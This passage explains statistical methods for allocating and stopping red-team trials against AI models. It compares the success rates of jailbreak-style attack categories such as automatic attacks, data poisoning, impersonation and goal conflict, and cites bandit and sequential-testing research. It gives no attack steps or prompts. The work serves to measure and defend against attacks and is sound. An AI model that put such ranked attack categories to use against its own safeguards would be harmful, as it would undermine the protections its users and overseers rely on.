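A red team can learn more from new trials by dividing them unequally among the categories. The gap between the top two, automatic attacks and data poisoning, has a standard error of 6.5 points, mostly because of uncertainty about automatic attacks. Another 147 dialogues with automatic attacks would bring their total to 198, the same as data poisoning's, and reduce the standard error to 4.0 points. Another 147 with data poisoning would reduce it only to 6.3.

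Once two samples are the same size, dividing later trials unequally gains little. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) studied the bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain options to try next. They showed that equal sampling is nearly optimal in most cases for comparing two success rates. With more than two, equal sampling wastes trials, because poor options need far fewer to rule out.

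One classic method drops each option as soon as it is clearly worse than the leader. If the observed rates were the true rates, then by the sample size formula it would take about 340 trials to separate impersonation from automatic attacks, 160 for goal conflict and 60 for "no technique". Testing all nine categories equally would take about 5,600 trials, while dropping them in turn would take about 2,600. This rough comparison leaves out the extra trials needed to allow for repeated checks.

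Russo (2016) proposed top-two sampling in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*. After each result, the analyst calculates every option's probability of being the best, then tosses a coin to choose which of the top two to try next. The first two would be automatic attacks (85%) and data poisoning (11%). If the composites were included under the wide prior, they would replace these two and get the next trials.

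A more common method, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. It is designed to collect as many successes as possible during the test, so in the long run it gives almost all its trials to the apparent winner. Russo points out that it then needs a huge number of trials to confirm that the runner-up isn't better. Top-two sampling with a fair coin gains certainty at least half as fast as the best possible rule in the long run.

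### Stopping early

The other way to save trials is to stop when the answer is clear. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. Even with only two checks, one halfway and one at the end, the false positive rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method from clinical trials that uses the same stricter threshold at every check. For two checks, the threshold is 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep its 80% chance of success, the red team would have to plan for up to about 700 trials per category instead of 630. But if the observed rates were the true ones, it could stop halfway 46% of the time and would run about 530 trials per category on average.

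The savings can be much larger when the gap is large. Arviv and colleagues compared pairs of image-and-text models on a leaderboard. Early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the work when the gap was above 2 points, and usually saved nothing when it was below 1.2 points. Those thresholds depend on the size of the benchmark, so they don't carry over to a red team with a few hundred dialogues.

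A red team that can't decide in advance how many times to check its results could use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that an evaluator can check the results after every question and stop at any time.

Predicting some results can save further trials. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) describes a way to find the best of many models on a benchmark. The method predicts untested answers from the results of similar models, then uses real answers to correct the bias in those predictions. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit method to find the best model 95% of the time. A red team could try this with techniques instead of models, but it would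 first need results from many earlier techniques tested on the same requests. The Sapienza students' dialogues don't provide this because the students chose their own techniques and wording.

Adaptive testing deliberately makes sample sizes unequal again. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, that such methods may return only a winner instead of a full set of scores. A technique that fails its first few trials by bad luck may also get no more trials, which leaves its observed success rate too low. A red team that wants to publish a whole ranking should therefore give every technique a minimum number of trials before concentrating on the leaders, and log how it assigns the remaining trials.
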